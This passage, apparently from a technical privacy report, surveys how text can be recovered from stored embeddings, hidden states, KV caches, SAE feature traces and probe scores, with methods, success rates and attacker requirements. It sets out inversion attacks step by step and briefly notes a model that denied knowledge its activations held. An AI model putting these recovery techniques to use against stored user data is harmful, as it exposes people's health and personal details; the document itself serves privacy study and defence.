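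*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes the least access: the attacker has only vectors from an unknown model, with no matching texts and no way to query the model. The paper's method, vec2vec, works because different embedding models arrange texts in similar patterns. Two emails about invoices will be close together in both models' spaces, even if the two models represent them with very different numbers. Vec2vec trains a network to translate vectors from the unknown model's space into that of a known one. The network is trained to make the translated vectors resemble, as a group, real vectors from the known model, to return a vector to its starting point when it is translated there and back, and to preserve the distances between texts. The attacker can then use ZSinvert on the translated vectors to try to recover the text.

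In one test, a language model judged reconstructions of 50 emails from Enron, the failed energy company. For the most favourable pair of embedding models, it found that 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original email. For instance, an email to someone called John about that day's trades was reconstructed as a garbled line about "future transactions" and "John G".

But vec2vec needs a lot of vectors. It worked nearly as well with 50,000 from the unknown model as with a million, but with 10,000 the translated vector was closest to the right target only 1% of the time. A clinic with a few thousand patient notes would be hard to attack this way. vec2vec also did worse on medical text, because its training texts came from Wikipedia. When the two embedding models were built on different base models, the translation of a patient record was closest to the right target 1% to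 60% of the time, compared with at least 82% for Wikipedia texts.

An attacker may not need that much effort if they can find out which embedding model a service uses. Raelijohn and colleagues did this by sending a search system odd queries, such as random letters or "Short answer only", and comparing the documents it returned with those each candidate model would have retrieved. This works if the documents are public and the model is on the attacker's list of candidates. Most such models are available to anyone, so an attacker who identifies one can usually query it. Keeping the model's name secret is therefore weak protection.

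### Why exact match is a poor measure of harm

Suppose the woman from the first section wrote "I was diagnosed with multiple sclerosis in March and haven't told my employer", and an attack on the embedding returned "got my multiple sclerosis diagnosis in March, my boss doesn't know yet". The exact-match score is zero and few of the words are the same, but the reconstruction reveals both her diagnosis and that she has kept it from her employer. A reconstruction that got every word right except the name of the disease would score higher on word overlap and reveal less. A perfect reconstruction of "What are the symptoms of flu?" would reveal almost nothing about anyone.

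The clearest real evidence comes from hospital notes. Morris and colleagues used Vec2text to attack embeddings of notes from MIMIC-III, an American database of patient records. They used a version in which other researchers had inserted invented names where the real ones had been removed for privacy. Each note was cut to 32 tokens and contained at least one name. The attack recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but it recovered 89% of the full names. Some of the inexact recoveries were still close enough to be useful. In a note about an infant on a breathing tube, the attack changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson" but correctly recovered the mention of the tube. It did worse on specialist terms such as "hypoxic" than on general ones such as "transferred", so names may be easier to recover reliably than the details of an illness. Even so, someone who recovers only a name from a hospital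 note learns something about that person's health.

Word overlap is not much better than exact match as a measure of leakage. Zhang and colleagues tried to reconstruct Enron emails from the embeddings of four models, then asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. The model with the least word overlap (an F1 score of 22) had the highest leak rate, 92%, while the model with the most overlap (an F1 score of 64) had a rate of 86%. But "any information" is a broad criterion. If an email is about printing a picture, a reconstruction that mentions printing counts as a leak. The 92% figure therefore probably overstates the serious harm, while exact match understates it.

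An attacker can also test an embedding for particular facts without reconstructing the text. Jha and colleagues embedded 2,673 disease descriptions and looked for the ones closest to the embedding of each patient record. When they used the same embedding model for both, the ten closest descriptions included at least one correct disease for 76% to 100% of the records, depending on the model. A record can list several diseases, which makes a match easier. When they first had to translate the record embeddings from a model with a different base, the figure fell to 9% to 36%. Linking a disease to a particular patient's record is close to the kind of conclusion that the EDPB's No Inference criterion addresses.

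If the embedding of a guess has a similarity of exactly 1 to the stored vector, the attacker can be almost certain that the guess is the original text. A score just below 1 is much less informative. The second guess about Nabo Gass already had a similarity of 0.99, even though the birthday and town were wrong. Someone who doesn't have the original can't tell which details of such a guess are real. That offers some protection, but it could also lead people to believe something false about a real person, such as a diagnosis she never had.

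### Long and unfamiliar texts

Most of these results are for texts of a sentence or two, stored without added noise or compression. Morris and colleagues also tested vec2text on other datasets, and the scores fell as the texts got longer. Vec2text recovered 66% of the Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens, exactly. Its F1 score was 99 for those questions, 83 for claims about climate change at 73 tokens, and 52 for news articles at 128 tokens.

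The longer texts also tended to be less like the web passages in the training data, and many were scientific, so it's hard to say how much of the decline was due to length. Web passages about as long as the climate claims scored 86, only three points higher than the claims, which suggests that length caused more of the decline than the type of text did, at least in the recovery of individual words. With ZSinvert, Zhang and colleagues found an F1 score of about 50 at every length they tried between 16 and 128 tokens. Longer texts aren't necessarily safer when the attack recovers a smaller share of them, because half the words of a paragraph usually reveal more than half the words of a short sentence do.

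There is little evidence on texts longer than 128 tokens, although many embedding models accept thousands and people routinely use them on long passages. The topic of a two-page complaint would probably be recoverable from a single vector, and a phone number near the end probably wouldn't, but that is a guess from the trend in shorter texts. If it is right, a firm that stores one vector per sentence would preserve far more recoverable text than one that stores one vector per page.

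## How much of a prompt can be recovered from hidden states?

A stored layer of hidden states has a vector for every token, so it holds far more information than a single embedding. Researchers with these vectors and the model's weights have recovered short prompts exactly, and most of the words of a prompt more than 4,000 tokens long. They have recovered less when they had only one of the vectors or didn't have the weights.

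### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard language models are injective in the sense that two different prompts almost never lead to the same final hidden state. Many people had assumed otherwise because some individual steps inside a model lose information. Normalisation, for example, gives practically the same output for a vector and twice that vector.

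Write r(s; θ) for the last token's hidden state at the final layer when a model with weights θ reads the prompt s, and θ_T for the weights after T steps of training. The theorem is that, with probability one,

$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. It has several conditions. Each token may draw only on itself and earlier tokens, as in nearly all chatbots. The vocabulary and the maximum length must be finite. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The model's components must also be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Most current models meet this last condition, but the older ReLU function, which has a sharp corner, doesn't.

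The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take two different prompts, s and s', and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their final states. Since every component of the model is real-analytic, h is a real-analytic function of the weights.
2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A curve drawn on a sheet of paper is a set of this kind. It has no area, so a randomly chosen point has probability zero of lying on it.
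3. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If they differ in the last token, choose weights that make the final state depend only on that token and its position. If they differ earlier, make one attention head copy information from the first mismatch to the end.
4. There are finitely many prompts, and so finitely many pairs. The bad weights for all pairs together still have measure zero, and random initial weights avoid them with probability one.
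5. A training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. The trained weights therefore avoid the bad set too.

Someone could still build a model that violates the theorem, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. Rounding can also make two different hidden states equal.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

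The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the prompt. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens, which is too many to try against a single final state.

The search becomes manageable if the attacker has the state of every token at some layer. Nikolaou and colleagues call their method SipIt. It works from left to right, using the fact that a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it:

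1. The attacker runs candidate first tokens through the model up to the stored layer and compares each result with the first stored state. Only the true token, say "I", should match.
2. The attacker keeps "I", appends candidate second tokens, and compares the results with the second stored state. This time " was" matches.
3. The attacker continues in the same way to the end of the message.

An attacker has to check each vocabulary token at most once per position, so a 20-token GPT-2 prompt takes no more than 20 × 50,257 = 1,005,140 checks. In practice, the attacker needs far fewer, because they can use the model's gradients to decide which candidates to try first.

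Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts of 20 tokens in the smallest version of GPT-2, and recovered every token of every prompt. Their method took 28 seconds on average, compared with about 65 minutes when they tried candidates in random order. A tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method can't have relied on guessing plausible English. They also recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens without error from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to 4 bits. On Llama they tried only 0.21% of the vocabulary per token. At that rate, the woman's 20-token message would take about 5,400 checks.

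### How much error the search can tolerate

A stored state may differ slightly from the one the attacker recomputes, for example if the provider saved it with fewer digits. Suppose the attacker has correctly recovered the earlier tokens. Let h_v be the state the model would compute if the next token were v, and let s be the true token. The stored vector is ĥ = h_s + e, where e is the error. Let Δ be the distance from h_s to the nearest state produced by any other token.

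If the error is shorter than half of Δ, the stored vector is close to the right state:

$$\|\hat h - h_s\| = \|e\| < \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

For any rival token v, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\hat h - h_v\| \;\geq\; \|h_s - h_v\| - \|e\| \;>\; \Delta - \frac{\Delta}{2} = \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

Every rival is therefore further away than the true token, and picking the nearest candidate gives the right answer.

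A closely related proof in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) shows that half the distance between two states is the exact limit on the error. A larger error can move the stored vector past the midpoint, closer to the wrong state. This is the worst case, in which the error points straight at the nearest other state. A random error in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about a 64th of its length in any one direction, so the nearest candidate is often still correct at much larger errors.

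Von Strauss also worked out what this means for rounding. If someone rounds each of a state's d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ, no number moves by more than δ/2, and the whole vector moves by at most √d · δ/2. Two states can't merge as long as

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where m is the smallest distance between any two of the states. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found among 100,000 prompts was 0.129 apart. For those prompts, any rounding step below 0.129/64, or about 0.002, is certain to keep the states distinct. Coarser rounding may do so as well. In tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models with up to 100,000 prompts, von Strauss found no two identical last-token states after rounding to 8 bits per number, and a small number after rounding to 4.

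The successful tests on Mistral and Llama applied 4-bit compression to the weights, not to the states. Compressing the weights changes the states the model computes, but an attacker can run the same compressed model and get matching states. These tests are therefore weak evidence about whether prompts can be recovered from states stored at 4 bits per number.

### Is a uniqueness proof a practical attack?

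The theorem that different prompts produce different hidden states doesn't by itself show that a prompt can be recovered in practice. If two prompts led to states that differed only in the fiftieth decimal place, the theorem would still hold, but no ordinary computer could tell the states apart. The proof also treats weights as real numbers with unlimited digits. Von Strauss points out that it doesn't strictly cover floating-point arithmetic, which all real models use, and that a proof of this kind doesn't cover common training techniques such as clipping.

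Whatever the theorem implies for real numbers, stored states have finite precision, so some long prompts must share a final state. In Llama-3.1-8B, a state of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes up 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so above roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states. Nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish, so this limit offers little reassurance to someone who wrote a long message in English.

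Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model or layer. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. For the small model Gemma 3-1B, this took more than 343 billion comparisons and again produced no collisions. Such samples can't prove that collisions never occur, but an attacker only needs one candidate to match clearly better than the rest at each step, and can check whether one does.

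The objection is stronger when only the last token's state remains. That state almost certainly corresponds to just one realistic prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no efficient way to find that prompt and leave the problem to future work.

### Detecting a failed recovery

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) use a different search to attack GPT-2's last layer. For each position, they start with an arbitrary input vector and adjust it until the model's output is close to the stored state. Then they test the real tokens nearest to the adjusted vector one by one. If none of them reproduces the stored state, they choose the nearest.

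On 10-token passages from web pages, this method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with up to 10,000 candidates and more adjustment steps. On the same kind of text, SipIt recovered all 100 prompts in the comparison and took 0.65 seconds per token, while the most accurate version of the first method took 30.6 seconds.

The attacker can also tell when a recovery has failed. After choosing a token, the attacker feeds it to the model and measures how far the resulting state is from the stored one. In tests, the accumulated error stayed at around 10⁻¹¹ for correct prompts. A wrong token made the error jump, and it kept growing because every later state depends on the earlier tokens. By the end of the prompt, the errors for right and wrong recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude.

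An attacker with only an embedding often can't tell which details of a guessed text are correct, but someone with the full sequence of GPT-2's hidden states can check the guess token by token and find where it is wrong.

The mistakes also tended to involve tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, because their input vectors lie close to those of many other tokens. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered names, technical terms and digits more reliably. A reconstruction of the woman's message might lose an "and" but would probably keep "sclerosis". However, the researchers tested only one small model and very short English texts.

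### Longer prompts and larger models

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, worked with much longer prompts and with models of up to 70 billion parameters. One attacker they consider is an outside safety auditor who receives hidden states to look for factual errors or misuse, and secretly keeps them. In their white-box attacks, the attacker is assumed to have the model's weights.

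These attacks reconstruct all the tokens at once instead of going from left to right. The attacker puts an adjustable vector in place of each token, runs the vectors through the model up to the stored layer, and changes them step by step until the resulting states match the stored ones. The attacker then replaces each vector with the nearest real token. The adjustments become unstable in deep layers, so Dong and colleagues build each vector from a fixed set of about 4,000 basis vectors and limit the weight on each one.

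They first tried prompts of up to 63 tokens on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. F1 scores here are out of 100.

| Stored layer | Exact matches | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 53% | 88 |
| 8 | 48% | 83 |
| 16 | 32% | 69 |
| 24 | 27% | 75 |
| 32 (last) | 4% | 56 |

(The figures for layer 2 come from a simpler version of the attack without basis vectors, which works well only in shallow layers.)

SipIt ran about as well on GPT-2's last layer as on its first, which suggests that the drop at deep layers has more to do with this search method than with those layers losing most of the prompt. The settings also mattered. To save time, Dong and colleagues used large adjustment steps for the deep layers, and much smaller ones in their later tests on long prompts.

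Those tests used the 25 longest prompts from each of two medical and two coding datasets and targeted the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. With the best settings, the average F1 scores were 97 and 98 on the medical datasets and 92 and 95 on the coding datasets. The attack recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt with an F1 score of 86.9. It recovered none of the long prompts perfectly, but the errors often left the meaning intact. In a 384-token account of a family dispute, it changed "friend" to "boyfriend" once and inserted some stray symbols, but the pregnancy, the former partner and the argument over a child's birthday party remained readable.

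Even more could be recovered from other models. The attack exactly recovered 50% to 64% of long coding prompts from Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model. It also worked on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, with an F1 score of 88 on mental health questions, but took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory as on the 8-billion-parameter model.

Dong and colleagues also tested black-box attacks, in which the attacker doesn't have the weights but can obtain hidden states for their own texts. If the target is a modified version of a public model, the attacker can train the public version to imitate it and then proceed as before. This gave F1 scores of only 31 to 43 on the mental health questions. Training a separate language model to translate hidden states into text worked better. After training on about 9,500 general prompts, the translator reached an F1 score of about 82 on prompts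 of around 1,000 tokens. It did badly on programming questions, which were too unlike its training examples. It also sometimes left out whole sentences, and because its output was still fluent, a reader might not notice the omissions.

### KV caches

The keys and values in a KV cache are computed directly from hidden states. In the first layer, a token's key is essentially its input vector multiplied by a fixed matrix and adjusted for position. In some older models, anyone with the weights can reverse the multiplication. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) did this for the original LLaMA-7B and recovered the input almost perfectly from the first layer, but got nothing readable from deeper ones. Many newer models use narrower matrices, which usually make the multiplication irreversible.

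Searching from left to right, much like SipIt, avoids this problem. The attacker computes keys and values for candidate tokens and looks for one that is far closer to the stored cache than the others. Luo and colleagues tried this on 1,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chats. They measured success with ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 1 how much of the original text is recovered in the right order. The basic version scored between 0.36 and 0.84 on five models, because it accepts the first candidate that stands out, which is sometimes wrong. When the attacker first ran known texts through the model to learn how close a true match should be, the score was at least 0.977 for all five models, whether the attack used the first, middle or last layer.

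An attacker needs only one layer of the cache, and the search is fast. For a model with a billion parameters, the basic search took about five seconds, or about two if the attacker tried only the eighth of the vocabulary to which the model assigned the highest probabilities.

However, the attacker's weights have to match the target model's. When Luo and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B's weights to attack a fine-tuned version of the same model, the calibrated search scored 0.87 on the first layer but only 0.12 on the middle one. An attack on a Llama-2-7B cache using LLaMA-7B's weights failed completely.

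Someone who has the complete cache and can run the model on it doesn't need to search. Luo and colleagues loaded a stored cache, added the instruction "Repeat the previous content", and had the model generate a reply. The replies scored between 0.29 and 0.69, so they were often incomplete, but the method takes hardly any skill. So even if a cache holds only tensors, a company that can load it can use its own model to recover some of the prompt.

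### When only one state survives

A provider could keep just the last token's hidden state for each message. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) studied how much of a text that state preserves. They trained a small network to convert the state into a few vectors that a second language model can read, and had that model write out the original text.

Zhao and colleagues used a second model to reconstruct text from hidden states. On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, it recovered about half of the words, with word-overlap scores of 0.48 out of 1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.64 for Gemma-7B. Scores were lower for longer texts. For Llama-3.1-8B, they fell from about 0.60 at 8 tokens to 0.36 at 64, and a smaller Llama model scored 0.30 at 128 and 256 tokens. The second model recovered the general topic much better than the wording. Its performance collapsed when states were paired with unrelated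 texts as a control, so it wasn't merely producing typical Wikipedia sentences.

They also tested short summaries of patients' symptoms, which were unlike the training data. The reconstructions usually sounded clinical and often kept the broad subject, but they got specific facts wrong and sometimes invented them, including an implausible body mass index. From the woman's last hidden state, an attacker would probably learn that she had written about an illness and her job. The reconstruction might name the illness correctly, but the attacker couldn't easily confirm it.

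A prompt is harder to recover without its hidden states, even for someone who has the model's weights. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover prompts from a model's output scores, with full access to the weights but no hidden states from the prompt. With GPT-2, they found the exact input for 94% of random 5-token strings, 13% of 8-token strings and 0.2% of 10-token strings. The longest natural text they recovered was 17 tokens. They note that the task is easier with activations at every position because the attacker can solve for one token at a time.

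### What an attacker needs, and what the provider has

| Method | Access to the model | Stored record | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SipIt (Nikolaou and colleagues) | Exact weights | Every token, any one layer | All 20-token prompts exact |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | Exact weights | Every token, last layer | 97.5% of 10-token prompts exact |
| White-box attack (Dong and colleagues) | Exact weights | Every token, one layer | F1 of 87 at 4,112 tokens |
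| Trained translator (Dong and colleagues) | States for the attacker's own texts | Every token, one layer | F1 of about 82 at around 1,000 tokens |
| Calibrated cache search (Luo and colleagues) | Exact weights, caches for known texts | Keys and values of every token, one layer | Nearly complete |
| Zhao and colleagues | States for many sample texts | Last token, one layer | About half the words at 16 tokens |

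All of these figures are for records with no deliberately added noise or rounding. The methods differ in how much precision they need. Dong and colleagues report that their white-box attack is sensitive to noise, whereas compressing the model's weights to 4 bits hardly affected their trained translator.

The company that runs the model has nearly everything in the table's second column. It has the exact weights, knows which layer it saved, and can compute states for any text. It also knows the standard instructions placed before each conversation, so its search could start at the user's first word. The rest depends on what it stored. The Gemini probes described earlier read one hidden state per token from a middle layer, and a team that saves those states to train a probe has the kind of record that SipIt needs. If the team saves only an average over the tokens, SipIt won't work, because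 it needs a separate state for each token. The company would also need the version of the model that produced the states, which may be a problem years later if it deletes old versions.

Outsiders have a harder time recovering prompts if the model's weights are secret. A thief who steals hidden states from a closed model has no weights to search with, and commercial services don't normally return hidden states that the thief could use to train a translator. If the company uses an open model such as Llama, the thief can download the weights.

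## What do feature traces and probe scores reveal?

A feature trace can expose the writer of a message in two ways. An attacker might use it to rebuild the message, though the evidence on this is indirect. A reader of the trace might also learn from the labels of the active features, without any attack, that the writer is ill, pregnant or afraid of her boss.

### From features back to text

Anyone with a trace and the matching SAE can run the decoder on the logged strengths to get an approximate hidden state x̂ for each token. They can then use a left-to-right search such as SipIt to look for the text whose hidden states are closest to those vectors.

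The approximation x̂ may be too rough for SipIt to recover the tokens reliably. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with 32,768 features, about 128 of them active per token. Its average squared error was 16.2% of the average squared length of the hidden states, so x̂ typically misses the true state by about 40% of that state's length (the square root of 0.162). SipIt is certain to pick the right token only if the error is less than half the distance to the nearest state that a different token would produce, and an error this large probably breaks that condition for many tokens. It would also undermine the check that Słowikowski and Majewski used to detect failed recoveries, which requires the right token to match the stored state almost perfectly.

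The error is partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) examines the part of the activation that SAEs fail to reconstruct. According to a summary by the physics and AI institute IAIFI, a linear transformation of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector. An attacker who has only the trace can't use this transformation to repair x̂, because it requires the original activation.

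In theory, the attacker can avoid this problem by running each candidate token through the model and then the SAE's encoder, and comparing the resulting features with the logged ones, rather than comparing x̂ with candidate hidden states. The SAE's error then doesn't matter, because the true token goes through the same steps as before and its features should match the log, apart from small numerical differences. The search works as long as no other token produces the same features at nearly the same strengths.

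The search would be much more likely to succeed with a log of every active feature at every token than with a list of the ten strongest features in a whole conversation. The attacker also needs the weights of both the model and the SAE. A provider has both, and anyone can download them for open models with public SAEs, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma models.

Nobody appears to have published a test of either search on feature traces from a language model, so the best available evidence comes from similar records.

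### Experiments on similar records

In many recent models, called mixtures of experts, some layers contain many subnetworks, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tried to recover text from a list of the chosen experts. Such a list resembles a feature trace without the strengths, because both record which few of many items were active for each token.

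The researchers trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of web text, paired with the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected for them. This open model from OpenAI selects 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. On new 32-token passages, the decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens. A simpler network that processed one token at a time recovered 63.1%, so the surrounding tokens helped a lot.

A feature trace has room for more information than these lists. The largest number of bits per token that each can hold, counting only which items are active, is

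$$24 \log_2 \binom{32}{4} \approx 363 \text{ (experts)} \qquad \log_2 \binom{32768}{64} \approx 664 \text{ (features)}$$

for an SAE with 32,768 features, 64 of them active. Identifying a token takes only 17 or 18 bits. Both figures are ceilings, and Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the expert choices really contain at most 206 bits. The two records also overlap in content, since *RouterInterp* (2026) uses SAE features to explain why a model picks particular experts.

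However, the expert lists covered every layer, including the earliest ones, and a feature log may cover only one. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't measure how well the attack works with fewer layers. They also didn't try it on other models or systematically test it on texts of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

A sparse record shows which units are active and how strongly. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, August 2026) separated these two parts in image models. The researchers kept the strongest 5% of activations in one layer of an image-recognition network and trained a decoder to rebuild the original image. They scored the results by visual similarity to the original, where 1 means identical.

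| What the decoder received | Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| All activations | 0.559 |
| Strongest 5%, positions and strengths | 0.435 |
| Positions only | 0.428 |
| Strengths at random positions | 0.145 |
| Random positions, no strengths | 0.142 |

The positions carried nearly all of the recoverable information. For photographs of faces, reconstructions made from positions alone matched the right person among 211 in 20.8% of cases, compared with 0.5% by chance, even though the decoder had never seen pictures of those people.

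This doesn't transfer directly to text. Each unit in that layer corresponds to a place in the picture, so a map of the active units is already a rough sketch. SAE feature numbers are arbitrary, but a decoder can learn from examples what each one stands for, as Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder did with experts. So I expect that deleting the strengths from a feature log but keeping the feature numbers would give little protection.

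Hoefler and colleagues also found that results depend on the type of attack. On faces, a direct search using only the positions scored 0.076, while the trained decoder scored 0.751, so a failed search is weak evidence that a record is safe.

A trace does lose some sensitive information. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested whether activations show that a particular document was used to fine-tune a model. Detectors did worse on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ than on the full activation, and recovered much of the lost signal from the residual x − x̂, the part the SAE leaves out. The residual was more informative than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE. A feature log doesn't include the residual, so it is probably weaker evidence than hidden states of whether someone's document was in the training data. Whether the log reveals what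 the document said is a separate question.

### Reading the labels

Suppose an employee tells a chatbot, "I'm pregnant and I'm scared my manager at the Leeds depot will cut my shifts." Here is an invented trace of her message, with one strong feature for each of several tokens:

| Token number | Feature label | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | First-person statements about oneself | 3.1 |
| 3 | Pregnancy and prenatal care | 9.4 |
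| 7 | Fear about future events | 6.2 |
| 9 | Managers and supervisors | 5.8 |
| 12 | Cities in northern England | 7.0 |
| 13 | Warehouses and logistics | 4.9 |
| 17 | Shift work and working hours | 6.6 |

An analyst who sees only the labels learns that the writer is probably pregnant, works shifts in a warehouse in the north of England, and is worried about her manager. If few of the warehouse's employees are pregnant, the manager could guess who she is. The analyst doesn't learn her exact words and can't be sure who is pregnant, because "My wife is pregnant" would probably activate several of the same features.

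Real labels can be just as specific. Der and colleagues' paper includes labels such as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "The word 'design' and its inflected forms", the second of which reveals an actual word. Some features concern religion or politics. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asked a model how Falun Gong practitioners outside China organise protests, and found an active feature for distributing leaflets, which the question didn't mention. The researchers read the features at the start of the model's reply, so a trace can also show what the model associates with a question.

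Feature labels are often enough to match a trace to its text. In a test described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a language model used a list of features to pick out the right conversation turn from ten random ones. It succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary per-token features, and 74% of the time with features from an SAE that Der and colleagues trained on the average hidden state of a whole turn. But the judge preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of the turn. A log can therefore lose much of the wording and still better summarize what someone talked about.

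The log usually needs to hold only feature numbers, with the labels in a separate dictionary. A thief who gets the numbers from a private SAE can't read them without that dictionary or the SAE. For public SAEs, anyone can look up many of the labels on sites such as Neuronpedia. If a company later improves its labels, its old logs become more revealing even though they haven't changed.

### Identifiers and personal attributes

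The clearest evidence that features reveal personal identifiers comes from a commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector for the Japanese technology firm Rakuten, which wanted to filter personal information out of messages to its AI agents. The detector runs each message through Llama-3.1-8B, converts a middle layer's hidden states into SAE features, and uses only those features to classify each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

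Goodfire trained a classifier to detect personal information from a model's features. It used invented messages for training because real ones were too sensitive, but the classifier still worked on Rakuten's real English and Japanese traffic. Its F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same model to find the personal information. Someone with a feature log could use the same kind of classifier to find where a person gave her name or address, but not what the name or address was.

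*PrivacyScalpel* (Frikha, Ar Razi et al., 2025) found features linked to email addresses by checking which were strongest on Enron emails containing addresses. In models trained on those emails, suppressing such features cut the rate at which the models gave out real addresses from 5.15% to as low as zero. This shows that the features matter for producing addresses, but not that anyone could read a particular address from them.

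Activations also encode facts that a writer never states. In 2024, Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender and education from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and Bazzani and Mossing tested it in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

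Bazzani and Mossing had a small model, Qwen3-8B, guess which of three age groups a blog post's author belonged to and which of nine native languages an essay's writer spoke, after removing texts that gave the answer away. The model guessed either from the text or from descriptions of its own activations at a few points in the text, and it nearly always did better with the descriptions. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did better still from the text alone, so the information was already in the text. But a provider that deletes the text and keeps the activations can still use them to guess these attributes.

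### Asking questions about an activation

An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and, early in its processing, add a stored activation v to the oracle's own hidden state h at each placeholder:

$$h' = h + \|h\| \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

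The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the method works for activations of very different sizes. The user then types a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Training used about a million examples and, for Qwen3-8B, took ten hours on one high-end GPU. In one test, the oracle identified the gender that a model had been trained to assume for its users, although the model's answers denied any knowledge of it. That gender came from the model's training, so the test doesn't measure how well an oracle can infer the gender of someone who writes a message.

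*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on medical text, which is closer to the privacy question. The researchers kept a single hidden state, the one for the last token, from each of 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. They compared an Activation Oracle with their own method, AVPO, which reconstructs a text from the hidden state and then answers questions from that text. All scores run from 0 to 1.

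| | Activation Oracle | AVPO | Guessing without the activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex correct | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Age correct within two years | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Main complaint | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Name correct | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Name invented | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

From one vector, the oracle almost always identified the patient's sex and scored about half marks on the complaint. It made up the patient's name in 99% of cases, so anyone who believed its answers would attach real symptoms to the wrong person.

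Researchers often worry that these tools don't explain a model's thinking at all. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a tool trained to predict nearby text can answer by rewriting the input. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, say this makes oracles hard to evaluate. The privacy risk remains even if the tools only rewrite the input, because they have still recovered the message.

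These tools read hidden states rather than feature traces. Someone with a trace could compute x̂ and give an oracle that instead of the hidden state, but it is unknown how much less accurate the oracle would be.

### When the labels are wrong

A feature log can also record things that aren't true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the stage where the SAE method becomes less reliable. Der and colleagues, for example, had Claude write each label from the 25 examples that activated the feature most strongly. Those examples might all be about pregnant women, while the feature also activates more weakly on text about pregnant dogs or pregnant characters in novels. A vet who asks about a spaniel's due date could then get "Pregnancy and prenatal care" in her log.

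Anyone who still has the message can spot the mistake at once, but after the provider deletes the text, an analyst may have only the label. Even a correct label can mislead if the writer was asking for a friend or drafting a short story.

### Probe scores

A single probe score reveals almost nothing about the wording of a message. In the usual two-byte format, a number between 0 and 1 can take about 15,000 values, while Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so one score can't identify even one token. The score does reveal a judgement about the message, and sometimes about the writer. A score of 0.93 from a probe for suicidal intent could harm the writer even if it is wrong, whereas the same score from a probe for computer code is harmless.

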